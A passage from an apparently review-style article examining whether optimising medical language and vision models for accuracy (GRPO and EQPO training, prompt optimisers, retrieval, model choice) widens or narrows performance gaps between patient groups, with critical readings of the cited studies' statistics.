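Which patient group loses influence therefore depends on the stage of training. Suppose there are 900 questions about a majority group, which the model gets right half the time, and 100 about a minority group, which it gets right 10% of the time. About 893 majority questions and 57 minority questions give a signal, so minority questions make up 6% of those that give a signal, although they are 10% of the data. If training later raises the success rate to 99% for the majority and 50% for the minority, only about 70 majority questions still give a signal, compared with 99 minority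 questions, and the minority's share rises to 59%.

GRPO therefore shifts training towards questions that the model sometimes gets right, whichever patient group they concern. The disadvantage is for cases the model almost never solves. A missing training signal does no harm when the model has already mastered a question, but if the model always fails on a group's cases, its performance for that group may never start to improve. More attempts help if the model occasionally succeeds. For a question it gets right 10% of the time, increasing the number of attempts from 8 to 32 cuts the chance of no signal from 43% to about 3%.

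### How EQPO changes the weights

*FairGRPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proposed a version of GRPO that gives more weight to small and poorly served patient groups. It was first posted in October 2025 and later renamed EQPO. A version of the paper also appeared at a workshop on generative AI for health.

EQPO starts with the ordinary GRPO scores. For each dataset, and for each patient group within it, the program calculates a "temperature":

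- temperature = √(number of questions) × mean reward

It then divides each score by both temperatures:

- new score = GRPO score / (dataset temperature × group temperature)

Finally, it divides all the new scores in the batch by their standard deviation to keep the overall size of the update stable.

Suppose one dataset in a batch has 81 questions about younger patients, with a mean reward of 0.6, and 9 about older patients, with a mean reward of 0.3. The group temperatures are 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 and 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so each score for an older patient gets six times the weight of a score for a younger patient. The older patients' share of the total weight rises from 10% to 40%.

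EQPO does not help with cases where every attempt fails, because dividing a score of zero still gives zero. It can only amplify the occasional successes in a group for which the model performs poorly.

Dai and colleagues calculate that if a majority group is 100 times as large as a minority group, the minority's share of the total improvement is 1.0% under GRPO and 9.1% under EQPO, about a 9.2-fold increase. The GRPO share is calculated as 1 / (1 + 100) and the EQPO share as √1 / (√1 + √100).

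This result is theoretical and depends on several assumptions. The groups must start with similar accuracy and be similarly difficult, and training on one group must not systematically favour the other. The calculation also assumes that the typical size of a GRPO score is constant, although scores are zero when all attempts succeed or all fail. Finally, it assumes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but the researchers switched that penalty off in their experiments.

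### What the experiments found

The researchers trained models on seven public imaging datasets with about 280,200 samples in total. About three-quarters of the samples were chest X-rays, and the rest were head CT scans, mammograms, lung ultrasounds and close-up photographs of skin lesions. The researchers compared men and women, where the data recorded sex, and four age bands: 18–25, 26–50, 51–75 and 76 or over. They did not compare racial groups.

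This comparison is better controlled than those in the fine-tuning studies. The GRPO and EQPO versions of each model had the same starting point, data and right-or-wrong reward, with ten attempts per question, so they were meant to differ only in their objective.

The main performance measure was F1, which combines sensitivity (the true positive rate, TPR) with the positive predictive value (PPV):

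- F1 = 2 × PPV × TPR / (PPV + TPR)

The table gives results for three models that accept images and text. The F1 gap is the difference in F1 score, where 1 is perfect, between the best-served and worst-served groups. The last two columns give the gaps in sensitivity and positive predictive value, in percentage points.

| Model and training | Accuracy | F1 | F1 gap | Equal opportunity difference | Predictive parity gap |
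|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QoQ-Med3-8B, GRPO | 76.62% | .3008 | .0918 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| QoQ-Med3-8B, EQPO | 78.66% | .3020 | .0526 | 5.5 | 22.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 80.45% | .2550 | .0973 | 9.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, EQPO | 80.75% | .2647 | .0452 | 5.5 | 16.8 |
| MedGemma-4B, GRPO | 80.02% | .3123 | .0795 | 6.5 | 22.4 |
| MedGemma-4B, EQPO | 81.83% | .3218 | .0721 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| MedGemma-4B, EQPO without group labels | 79.23% | .3513 | .1067 | 11.6 | 25.2 |

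On QoQ-Med3-8B, EQPO reduced the F1 gap by 43% and the equal opportunity difference by nearly half, and raised accuracy by two points. Training for correct answers alone had therefore produced a model that was less accurate, and less fair on these two measures, than the one EQPO produced from the same data. This supports complaint (c), that a group does worse than it would under another available system. But EQPO widened the predictive parity gap on both QoQ-Med3-8B and Qwen, so the reliability of a positive result varied more between groups.

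On MedGemma, the F1 gap fell only from .0795 to .0721. Across four training runs, it averaged .0753 with GRPO (standard deviation .0059) and .0724 with EQPO, a difference well within the variation between runs. The average equal opportunity difference was slightly wider with EQPO (6.8 points against 6.3). The predictive parity difference improved more clearly, falling from 20.9 points to 13.0, and accuracy rose by one point.

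A higher accuracy score does not necessarily mean that the model was right about more patients. The program scores each possible diagnosis as a separate yes-or-no question, so a model earns credit for every disease it correctly leaves out. This is how accuracy can be near 80% when F1 is only about 0.3. The averages also give every dataset equal weight, so 96 ultrasound records count as much as 6,625 skin images.

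#### EQPO without group labels

Many datasets lack demographic labels, so the researchers also tested a version of EQPO that doesn't need them. It clusters questions by their pattern of rewards across the ten attempts, then gives more weight to small or difficult clusters. In the mammogram data and one of the skin datasets, the smaller cluster contained mainly older patients.

On MedGemma, this version had the highest F1 of any method tested but a wider F1 gap than GRPO (.1067 against .0795). Compared with GRPO, F1 rose in 22 of the 33 combinations of dataset and patient group, fell in nine and stayed the same in two. These results are more favourable than the overall figures, which suggest a trade-off between performance and fairness. The largest rise was for the oldest mammography patients, from .238 to .460, which increased the gap between age groups in that dataset. The mammography gap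 varied greatly between training runs, though, so this rise may not be reliable.

On QoQ-Med3-8B, the version without labels reduced the F1 gap from .0918 to .0715. When the researchers assigned questions to clusters at random, the gap still fell to .0810, so about half of the reduction may not have depended on clustering patients correctly.

The two main improvements in the paper's abstract, both measured on MedGemma, come from different versions of EQPO. EQPO with labels had a predictive parity gap 27.2% smaller than that of GRPO combined with Group DRO (which gives more weight to the group with the highest loss). EQPO without labels had an F1 score 12.5% higher than ordinary GRPO, but its predictive parity gap was wider. With labels, EQPO's gain in F1 over GRPO was only 3%.

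#### Gains in some datasets, collapse in others

Dai and colleagues report that EQPO with labels raised MedGemma's F1 in 25 of the 33 combinations, but their detailed tables for the same model show F1 rising in 18, falling in 14 and unchanged in one. In those tables, F1 rose for every chest X-ray group and fell for every mammography group and every group in HAM10000, a skin dataset.

The results for ISIC-2020, another skin dataset, are more worrying. After EQPO training, MedGemma's sensitivity, averaged over "benign" and "malignant", was 50% in every age and sex group. A model that calls every lesion benign gets this result, because it identifies all the benign lesions and none of the cancers. MedGemma's accuracy was still 89% for the oldest patients and at least 97% for the others, because cancer was rare. The equal opportunity difference was zero only because the model failed to detect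 cancer in any group (a floor effect). After ordinary GRPO, MedGemma found at least a few of the cancers.

On mammograms, MedGemma trained with EQPO also had the scores of a model that always gives the same answer. There were five possible categories, so average sensitivity was 20% in three of the age bands. In the oldest band it was 33%, presumably because that group's test images included only three of the categories. The equal opportunity difference was therefore 13 points, even though the model appears to have treated the groups identically.

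Ordinary GRPO has this problem too, since it produced the same pattern as EQPO in Qwen on both datasets. When one answer is nearly always correct, a right-or-wrong reward lets a model score well by giving that answer every time. Once all ten attempts at each case give that answer, neither the common cases nor the rare cancers produce a training signal, because the attempts at any one case are all correct or all wrong. Weighting patients by age and sex cannot correct this, because the neglected patients are those with the rare diagnosis. The weights would also need to take the diagnosis into account.

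### Whether fairness deteriorates during training

Dai and colleagues also claim that fairness worsens over the course of training with ordinary reinforcement learning. If true, this would be direct evidence that optimising for correct answers makes performance less equitable. They measured the F1 gap every five training steps for GRPO and EQPO. By the end of the run, EQPO's gap was about 57% smaller.

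Their description of the curves supports a weaker claim. They write that EQPO's gap was lower and that the difference between the two methods kept growing. That would also happen if GRPO's gap stayed level while EQPO's fell. To show deterioration, they would need to report that GRPO's gap was larger at the end of training than at the start, preferably in several runs. Their tables don't give results for any of the three models before training, so readers cannot make this comparison.

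The paper's theoretical argument predicts that the performance gap between groups will grow, because larger groups supply more of the updates. But after GRPO training, MedGemma's F1 was highest for patients aged 18–25 in five of the six datasets with detailed results. Young adults are probably one of the smallest groups in mammography and skin cancer data. Their cases may be easier, which would mean that difficulty affects performance more than the number of updates does.

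No independent team appears to have repeated the EQPO experiments. A replication should include the untrained model and larger test sets. The chest X-ray test set had only 225 records, even though the training set had more than 212,000.

### Text-only models

EQPO's results come from models that read medical images, so they may not apply to a model that reads notes or answers written questions. No published study appears to have trained a text-only medical model using GRPO with a reward based only on whether answers were correct, and then reported its accuracy for each patient group before and after training.

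The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning widens gaps comes from general-purpose language models. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender of the person described. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved the overall quality of a model's responses but increased the differences in quality between demographic groups.

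GRPO cannot correct such differences directly, because it scores each prompt separately and does not compare accuracy between prompts. Suppose a model answers a medical question correctly in six of eight attempts when the patient is a man and in two of eight when the patient is a woman. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, 0.75 for the man's version and 0.25 for the woman's, and divides the results by their standard deviation. The scores of the correct attempts then add up to about 3.5 in both versions. Training therefore reinforces correct answers equally strongly in both, although accuracy on the woman's version is 50 percentage points lower and has much more room to improve.

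The source of the reward also matters. Demir and colleagues used a reward model, a separate program that learns from human preferences to score written responses, instead of an answer key. The reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white person or a man. If it adds the same amount to every response to a prompt, GRPO removes the difference by subtracting the mean score for that prompt. But if it gives higher scores to a warm tone for one group and a direct list for another, GRPO will train the model to answer the two groups differently.

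In a multiple-choice exam, the correct option earns a reward of 1 whoever the patient is, so this finding is more relevant to training on open-ended medical advice than to training on MedQA. *Clinical-R1* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods such as GRPO mainly reward correctness, while medicine has several objectives, which gives developers a reason to move towards open-ended rewards. Any added reward that relies on another model's judgement could bring in that model's biases, so developers would need to test it on matched pairs of patients first.

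Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Agent Group is the Future of Digital Health*, used a mixed reward of this kind on a text-only medical system. They built a team of ten small language models that propose diagnoses, look up evidence, check safety and agree on an answer. Their version of GRPO rewarded sound deductions, use of evidence and safety as well as correct answers, and raised the Llama-based team's accuracy on MedQA from 84.6% to 90.3%.

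That score covers all the questions together, so it does not show whether results improved for every patient group. A team whose members check one another's work may also respond to training differently from a single model.

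## Choosing prompts, examples and retrieved text for accuracy

Developers can raise a model's score without retraining it if they change the text supplied with each case, such as instructions, worked examples or passages from a medical library. Before-and-after tests are simpler than with fine-tuning, because researchers can run the same model on the same patients with each version of the text.

### Prompt selection as an algorithm

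Prompt selection has four steps:

1. Write or generate a set of candidate prompts.
2. Run the model with each candidate on the same development cases.
3. Calculate each candidate's average score.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest average.

In *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, researchers did something similar with Dutch emergency department reports. They started with a minimal prompt and tried additions such as an explanation of the symptom or a rule about negations, keeping the minimal prompt where none improved performance. On 236 reports, the selected prompts raised average sensitivity from 81.0% to 85.9% and average specificity (the share of absent symptoms correctly marked absent) from 92.9% to 94.3%.

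Suppose a developer tries three prompts on 500 development cases, 400 about patients in group A and 100 about patients in group B.

| Prompt | Group A correct | Group B correct | All cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 (80%) | 70 (70%) | 390 (78.0%) |
| 2 | 340 (85%) | 65 (65%) | 405 (81.0%) |
| 3 | 324 (81%) | 77 (77%) | 401 (80.2%) |

The algorithm keeps prompt 2, which is the least accurate of the three for group B. A developer who chose by worst-group performance would keep prompt 3, which is 0.8 points less accurate overall but 12 points more accurate for group B. Prompt 2 has the higher overall accuracy only because most of the cases come from group A. With 250 cases from each group and the same accuracy within each group, overall accuracy would be 79% for prompt 3 and 75% for prompt 2.

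Prompt 2's place may also be due to chance, because it leads prompt 3 by only four cases. Suppose that in 60 cases one prompt is right and the other wrong, with prompt 2 right in 32 and prompt 3 in 28. If the prompts were equally good, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about √60, or eight cases.

Testing more prompts makes it more likely that the best score is partly due to chance. If 20 prompts were all truly 80% accurate and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 83% on average. Prompts tend to fail on the same cases, so the best score is usually inflated by less than this. Chance has a larger effect when prompts are chosen by worst-group performance, because it is measured on fewer cases. In the example, the standard error of prompt 3's accuracy is 4.2 points in group B and 1.8 points overall.

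### Automatic optimisers

Software can now write and test the candidates. Singhvi, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Triage*, compared four such optimisers on medical images:

- Random search tries different small sets of labelled examples in the prompt and keeps the best set.
- MIPROv2 also drafts several instructions. It then uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from the scores so far which combination of instruction and examples to try next.
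- SIMBA repeatedly edits the instruction or the examples and tests each edit on a small batch of cases.
- GEPA rewrites the instruction after examining how the model reached its answers.

*MEMO* (2026), a paper on language models that play games, describes GEPA's procedure in more detail. GEPA scores a prompt on some examples, collects feedback on the answers and uses it to generate a new prompt. It tests the new prompt on a mini-batch (a small sample of cases) and keeps it if the score has risen. It then picks one of the best prompts found so far and repeats the process until it reaches a set number of evaluations.

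GEPA can miss a small patient group by chance. About 36% of mini-batches of 20 cases will include nobody from a group that makes up 5% of patients, so GEPA could keep a prompt that harms these patients without ever testing it on one of them. The procedure offers some protection because, when GEPA picks a prompt to improve, it considers prompts that do best on particular cases, even if their average is lower. A prompt that suits a few unusual patients can therefore stay in the pool, but GEPA normally returns the prompt with the highest average.

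Singhvi and colleagues ran the optimisers on ten models and five tasks. In 45 of the 50 combinations, at least one optimiser beat the handwritten prompt. They repeated each optimisation three times, each with a different sample of 500 training examples, and the results sometimes varied widely. When random search optimised MedGemma's prompt for classifying skin tone, the average score was 27.6%, with a 95% interval of 72.4 points either way.

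MedGemma accounted for three of the five combinations in which no optimiser helped. On chest X-rays, it scored 37.5 (out of 100) with the handwritten prompt and between 25.7 and 32.7 with the optimised ones. A prompt that scores best on the development cases can therefore do worse on new patients than the one it replaces.

Optimised prompts can also contain medical rules that suit some patients better than others. SIMBA's prompt for diagnosing skin lesions told a Llama model to put benign conditions among its top three diagnoses when a lesion was small, dark and round with a fairly clear border. This rule might work better on some skin tones than others. The dataset records skin tone, and Singhvi and colleagues used those labels for a separate task, but reported diagnostic scores only for all the images together. A breakdown by skin tone would have been imprecise anyway, because there were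 only 104 test images across three bands of skin tone.

Some improvements probably help every patient group about equally. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test from 85.2% to 90.8%, partly by specifying the answer format, which turned near misses into correct answers. The same change could improve a medical model's answers, whoever the patient is. The paper warns that one optimisation run does not establish how stable the gain is.

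There is also evidence that optimised prompts can work beyond the data used to choose them. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) used GEPA to help models find mistakes in clinical notes. The prompts usually helped even more on notes from a second source than on those from the source used for optimisation. The paper also suggests that very small models may be more prone to over-specialise.

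No published study appears to have run an optimiser such as MIPROv2 or GEPA for accuracy alone on clinical data and measured results for each patient group before and after. To do so, researchers would only need to add group labels to tests like those of Singhvi and colleagues. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) measured results by group, but it used non-medical data and an optimiser that received fairness scores as feedback.

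### How people word their questions

Exam questions and doctors' notes are written in professional language, while patients describe their problems in their own words. A prompt chosen by testing it on professionally written cases may work less well for people who write differently.

In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) tested whether wording associated with different groups changes a model's answers. They asked Llama 2 to rephrase questions as if a White woman, White man, Black woman or Black man were asking. A second model then predicted people's incomes from the rephrased questions. Its accuracy was 60% with the "Black woman" wording, 70% with both "White" wordings and 75% with the "Black man" wording. Answers to the "Black woman" wording also varied most between rephrasings.

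When Zhong and colleagues took a majority vote over several rephrasings, the largest difference between two groups' answers fell from 0.16 to about 0.09 on their measure of divergence. These results come from a small model and a non-medical task. One language model produced the wordings by imitating how each group writes, so they may reflect stereotypes more than real writing.

*Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (2026) found a much smaller effect. Accuracy was 82.4% for questions in the style of someone with low literacy and 83.4% for questions in the style of an expert at writing prompts, a gap of one point (95% interval 0.1 to 1.9). Rewriting all the questions into a standard form halved the gap and raised accuracy for every style, with the low-literacy style rising to 83.4%.

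### Choosing a system prompt for the worst-served wording

A system prompt is an instruction that the developer places before every user's question. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, tested whether choosing a system prompt by its average score leaves some users with poor answers. They had GPT-5.4 write 55 system prompts for each subject, with aims such as preserving important information or giving practical detail.

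One of Xu and colleagues' two benchmarks, MIRA, is medical, and the other concerns consumer finance. MIRA's 60 questions each come in 24 versions, combining English or Chinese, high or low health literacy, formal or colloquial style, and three sentence patterns. The study's "groups" are these 24 versions, so they represent ways of asking a question rather than patients with a recorded race, sex or age. Xu and colleagues treat only the literacy difference as a matter of fairness. Across the 55 prompts, questions that signalled low health literacy got less complete answers.

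A language model scored every answer on three measures: whether it weakened or left out important information, how complete it was, and how useful it was in practice. That gives 72 combinations of measure and group. Xu and colleagues chose prompts using 20 questions and tested them on the other 40. Their selection methods included:

- best average: the prompt with the best mean over the 72 scores
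- best worst case: the prompt whose worst score is least bad, which applies the principle of Group DRO
- constrained mixture: a set of prompts, each used for a certain share of questions, that makes the worst score as good as possible while the mean on the development questions stays within 0.5% of the best-average prompt's

The table gives the mean score and the worst score on the medical test questions. Lower scores are better.

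| Model | No system prompt | Best average | Constrained mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.256 / 2.605 | 1.872 / 2.200 | 1.894 / 2.184 |
| DeepSeek | 2.191 / 2.500 | 1.927 / 2.211 | 1.893 / 2.195 |
| GLM5 | 2.430 / 2.650 | 1.989 / 2.300 | 1.993 / 2.305 |
| Gemma | 2.539 / 2.800 | 2.107 / 2.375 | 2.113 / 2.366 |
| Llama | 2.747 / 3.125 | 2.598 / 2.900 | 2.608 / 2.865 |

The best-average prompt improved the worst score for all five models. Averaged over the models, the worst score improved about as much as the mean (0.34 versus 0.33). The gap between the two narrowed for three models, but it widened from 0.22 to 0.31 for GLM5 and very slightly for Gemma. The group with the worst score may have changed, so a group that started with good answers could still have ended up with worse ones.

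Protecting the weakest group barely worsened the mean score but brought little benefit. Compared with the best-average prompt, the constrained mixture worsened the mean by 0.002 and improved the worst score by 0.014 on average, although GLM5's worst score became slightly worse. The mean of the worst quarter of scores improved for every model, by about 0.017 on average. For DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama, the best-worst-case prompt had the same results as the best-average prompt.

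This before-and-after experiment is evidence against the idea that choosing prompts by average score must harm the weakest group. But the design favoured average selection in two ways. Every group had the same number of questions, so no large group could dominate the average as group A did in the invented example. And all 55 prompts were meant to make answers more informative, which should help people however they ask. A hospital that tests prompts mostly on one group of patients would lack the first advantage.

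The mixture also has the practical drawback that the hospital would have to assign a system prompt at random to each question, so two patients who ask the same thing could get answers written under different instructions.

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Prompts that ask for reasoning are among the most common ways to improve accuracy. Zhu and colleagues encouraged their models to write out their thinking before making a prediction, and found that better prompts often improved both accuracy and fairness. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) compared three prompts. The basic prompt asked for the most probable diagnosis, the chain-of-thought prompt added an instruction to think step by step, and the self-consistency prompt added an instruction to repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile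 the results.

Self-consistency normally means running a model several times and taking the most common answer, as Medprompt does. Here the model was only instructed to do this within a single reply, so the result may not apply to voting across separate runs.

The researchers made eight versions of each of 286 published radiology cases, changing only the patient identity to cover every combination of four races or ethnicities and two sexes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed every version three times from a written description of the images and three times from the images themselves. Radiologists judged the answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over the eight identities.

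| Model and input | Basic | Self-consistency | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text only | 81.6% | 81.6% | 81.5% |
| Claude, text only | 55.0% | 54.5% | 55.2% |
| Gemini, text only | 55.4% | 55.4% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5, images | 49.7% | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude, images | 25.1% | 24.7% | 25.3% |
| Gemini, images | 26.4% | 26.4% | 26.2% |

The prompts made almost no difference to accuracy, but the number of statistically significant differences between identities fell from ten with the basic prompt to four with self-consistency and none with chain of thought. Six of the ten were racial differences among female patients when the models saw images. GPT-5, for example, answered 48.4% of the cases correctly when the patient was a Black woman and 51.0% when she was White or Hispanic. The other two prompts produced no significant racial differences among women in the image tests.

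The text-only results were less consistent. Claude had three significant racial differences among men when given the self-consistency prompt, and Gemini had one when given the basic prompt. Gemini also had two differences between the sexes, one favouring Black men and the other White women. GPT-5 had no significant differences in the text-only tests.

Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting may reduce bias, but they did not correct for multiple tests. They ran 216 comparisons between races and 72 between sexes, and 14 of these 288 were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. The smallest P value they report for the 14 is .02. Even a simple correction for the six racial comparisons within each combination of model, sex and prompt would require a P value below about .008, so none of the racial differences would remain significant.

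The uneven split between the prompts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparisons overlap. Gemini's unusually high score for Hispanic women with the basic prompt (28.9%) contributed to three of that prompt's ten significant differences, so one score that is high by chance can produce several apparent biases. A better test would directly compare the size of the gaps between prompts.

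Accuracy hardly changed between the prompts, so this experiment could not show how optimising for accuracy affects patient groups, even if the prompts did differ in fairness. A developer choosing between them by average score would effectively be choosing at random.

### Examples from past patients

Prompts can include worked examples, which may suit some patient groups better than others. If a program picks the most similar past cases as examples, as Medprompt does, a patient from a small group may get poorer matches because there are fewer cases from that group to choose from.

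Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, measured patient groups before and after adding an example. They chose the examples for fairness as well as accuracy, so this is not a pure test of optimising for accuracy. The task was to predict which intensive care patients in MIMIC would die in hospital, and the model was Qwen3-32B. The method works as follows:

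1. Run the model on training patients and collect about 400 cases that it predicted wrongly.
2. Change only the patient's demographics in each case, and flag the case if GPT-4's prediction changes substantially.
3. For each new patient, find collected cases with a similar age, sex and race, then pick the one with the most similar clinical measurements.
4. Put that case and its true outcome in the prompt.

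About 30% of new patients had no sufficiently similar case, so the model made its prediction without an example.

With the method, the model ranked patients by risk more accurately, scoring 0.873 instead of 0.806 (random guessing would score 0.5). The gaps between patient groups in missed deaths also narrowed, but some groups did worse than before.

| Patients | Deaths missed, ordinary prompt | Deaths missed, with examples |
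|---|---|---|
| Men | 30.6% | 25.9% |
| Women | 22.3% | 25.6% |
| White | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Black | 19.3% | 24.8% |
| Aged 18–59 | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| Aged 60 and over | 32.3% | 29.6% |

The gap between men and women almost disappeared because the model found more of the deaths among men and missed more among women. The gap between White and Black patients closed because the model missed more deaths among Black patients and no fewer among White patients.

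However, the figures are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues report that overall sensitivity rose from 72.5% to 85.0%, so the model missed 15% of deaths. It cannot have missed 15% overall if it missed about 26% among both men and women. The group results may come from a different cut-off or contain an error, so both the harm to women and Black patients and the near-perfect equality between the groups are uncertain.

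### Textbooks and guidelines

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a library for text related to the case and adds it to the model's prompt. This could reduce bias by giving the model better evidence, but it could also increase bias if the library covers some groups' illnesses poorly or repeats outdated claims about race.

*Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* tested retrieval on MedQA questions in which the patient's gender or ethnicity should not affect the answer. The researchers compared GPT-4o Mini alone with versions that used two search methods to search textbooks or StatPearls, a medical reference library. They selected 300 pairs of questions that differed in the patient's gender and 300 pairs that differed in ethnicity.

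The model alone was right about 69–71% of the time, whatever the patient's identity. Retrieval raised accuracy to the low or mid 70s without creating a significant difference between identities. But with 300 questions per version and the statistical test the researchers used, only a gap of about seven points or more would have counted as significant, so the experiment could have missed a gap as large as the improvement in accuracy. Like any counterfactual test, it also could not detect whether the library contained less useful information about diseases that mainly affect one group.

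Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard (2026), in *Beyond Binary Audits*, studied retrieval in decisions about opioids after surgery. They gave models ten written cases, each with eight combinations of race and gender, and asked how large a supply to prescribe. The expert answer was always "low", meaning one week. The models first chose between one week and four weeks. The researchers then added two options, a two-week supply and "none of the above", without changing the patient details.

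They ran both versions with and without passages from 77 guidelines on pain management and surgical care. The search left out the patient's name and demographics, so every identity got the same passages. The table shows how often each model chose the expert's answer as the number of options rose from two to four.

| Model | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% → 10% | 96% → 56% |
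| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% → 68% | 95% → 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% → 59% | 95% → 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 15% → 0% | 88% → 63% |

Roy and colleagues summarise these results with a retention ratio, which is accuracy with four options divided by accuracy with two. Guidelines raised the average ratio from 0.47 to 0.85. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 nevertheless lost more percentage points with guidelines than without them when the number of options rose from two to four, mainly because guidelines had made them more accurate with two options. With four options, both were still far more accurate with guidelines.

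Because the correct answer was always "low", guidelines that recommend caution could raise the score without improving the model's judgement of individual patients. The accuracy test also had only ten distinct cases.

To measure consistency between patient identities, the researchers added details such as a history of chronic pain or mental illness to the same ten cases. The table shows how often the answer was the same for all eight identities when there were four options.

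| Model | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.0% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 13.0% | 90.5% |

Guidelines made three models more consistent but made GPT-4o-mini much less consistent. GPT-4o-mini's high consistency without guidelines seems to be a version of the floor effect. It chose the two-week supply for about 90% of these cases, so the identities nearly always got the same answer whatever the clinical details. With guidelines, it chose that option 58% of the time, so its answers could differ more between identities.

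Answers can vary more between identities without consistently disadvantaging one group. GPT-4o-mini's answers did not differ significantly overall by race and gender, with or without guidelines. Llama 3.1's answers did differ significantly without guidelines, but not with them. Part of that improvement may have occurred because guidelines almost eliminated answers with no identifiable dose, which made up about a quarter of Llama's answers without guidelines.

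## Choosing the most accurate model, or combining several

A hospital that buys a finished model can optimise for accuracy by choosing the one with the highest accuracy score. This choice does not change the models themselves, so the relevant complaint is (c), that another available model would have served a patient group better. Most of the evidence compares different systems, and only the studies that combine answers from several models include before-and-after tests.

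### Why a correlation across models is hard to interpret

Researchers can plot each model's accuracy against its gap, but the slope does not show what optimisation did to any of the models. In this invented example, two developers each tune a model for accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 78% → 82% | 10 → 12 points |
| Large model | 91% → 94% | 4 → 6 points |

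After tuning, the large model is more accurate than the other model and has a smaller gap between patient groups, although tuning widened the gap in both. The large model's size, training data or safety training could explain the smaller gap.

Arithmetic also links accuracy to the gap. In a counterfactual test with equal numbers of cases for two identities, and an average accuracy of at least 50%,

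- largest possible gap = 2 × (100% − average accuracy)

A model averaging 96% accuracy can have a gap of at most eight points, while one averaging 75% could have a gap of 50. The best models will therefore tend to have small gaps whatever they have learned about race or sex. Models close to guesswork will also have small gaps, because of the floor effect. The widest gaps may well occur in the middle, so the slope depends on which models a study includes.

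### FairMedQA's first results

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AMQA*, published the first version of FairMedQA. They started with 801 exam vignettes (short case descriptions) from MedQA and wrote six versions of each: White and Black, male and female, high-income and low-income. Language models produced the 4,806 variants in three steps:

1. One model wrote three sentences about the patient's social background.
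2. A second worked them into the vignette, with instructions to leave the medical facts alone.
3. GPT-4o Mini answered the new question. If the background failed to have the intended effect on its answer, the first model revised it, up to twice.

Four reviewers, two of them with medical training, then checked the variants and edited fewer than 100.

Xiao and colleagues tested five models. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate, at 89.9% on the original questions, and had the smallest gaps, while Qwen-Max had the largest. The last column for each model below is the column before it minus the published gap.

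| Comparison | GPT-4.1: gap | Right only for the first | Right only for the second | Qwen-Max: gap | Right only for the first | Right only for the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 14.9 points | 16.2% | 1.3% | 29.1 points | 31.5% | 2.4% |
| Male and female | 10.9 points | 13.3% | 2.4% | 28.1 points | 30.0% | 1.9% |
| High and low income | 13.2 points | 15.6% | 2.4% | 24.7 points | 26.8% | 2.1% |

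A hospital that chose GPT-4.1 for its accuracy would also have got the smallest gaps between patient groups. But Qwen-Max was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 and had larger gaps, so the more accurate model was not always the fairer one.

Despite its larger gaps, Qwen-Max was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 on all six kinds of variant, including those about Black, female and low-income patients. A hospital that chose DeepSeek-V3 for its smaller gaps would have got more wrong answers for every group. On this test, Qwen-Max had both the higher overall accuracy and the higher worst-group accuracy.

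A later version of FairMedQA covers twelve models. Its gaps range from 3 to 19 percentage points, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), compared with 11 to 29 points in the first version. The drop could be due to better models or to a change in the variants or the testing.

### How a test built to provoke bias enlarges the gap

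Gaps on FairMedQA are much larger than those on tests that change only a word or two. Xiao and colleagues compared FairMedQA with an older test that changes only the patient's gender or ethnicity, from *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz, 2024).

| Model | Sex gap, older test | Sex gap, FairMedQA | Race gap, older test | Race gap, FairMedQA |
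|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5 points | 14.1 points | 4.2 points | 18.7 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.5 points | 16.9 points | 1.1 points | 20.1 points |

The two tests use different questions, which may account for part of the difference, but the instructions for writing the backgrounds probably account for much more. Each background had to be either "favorable", meant to make the model more likely to choose the correct answer, or "unfavorable", meant to make it more likely to choose a wrong one, if possible by hinting at another diagnosis. In the published example, the White patient gets the favourable background and the Black patient gets the unfavourable one.

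In that example, a 67-year-old man's ears ring after chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and the reader has to say how the drug responsible fights the cancer. The White version of the patient is heterosexual, lives in a wealthy suburb, attends a nationally recognised cancer centre and understands his treatment. The Black version is bisexual, lives in a poor urban area, attends a community clinic and is confused about his treatment. His insurance also ruled out some standard drug regimens, which matters because the reader has to infer which drug he took.

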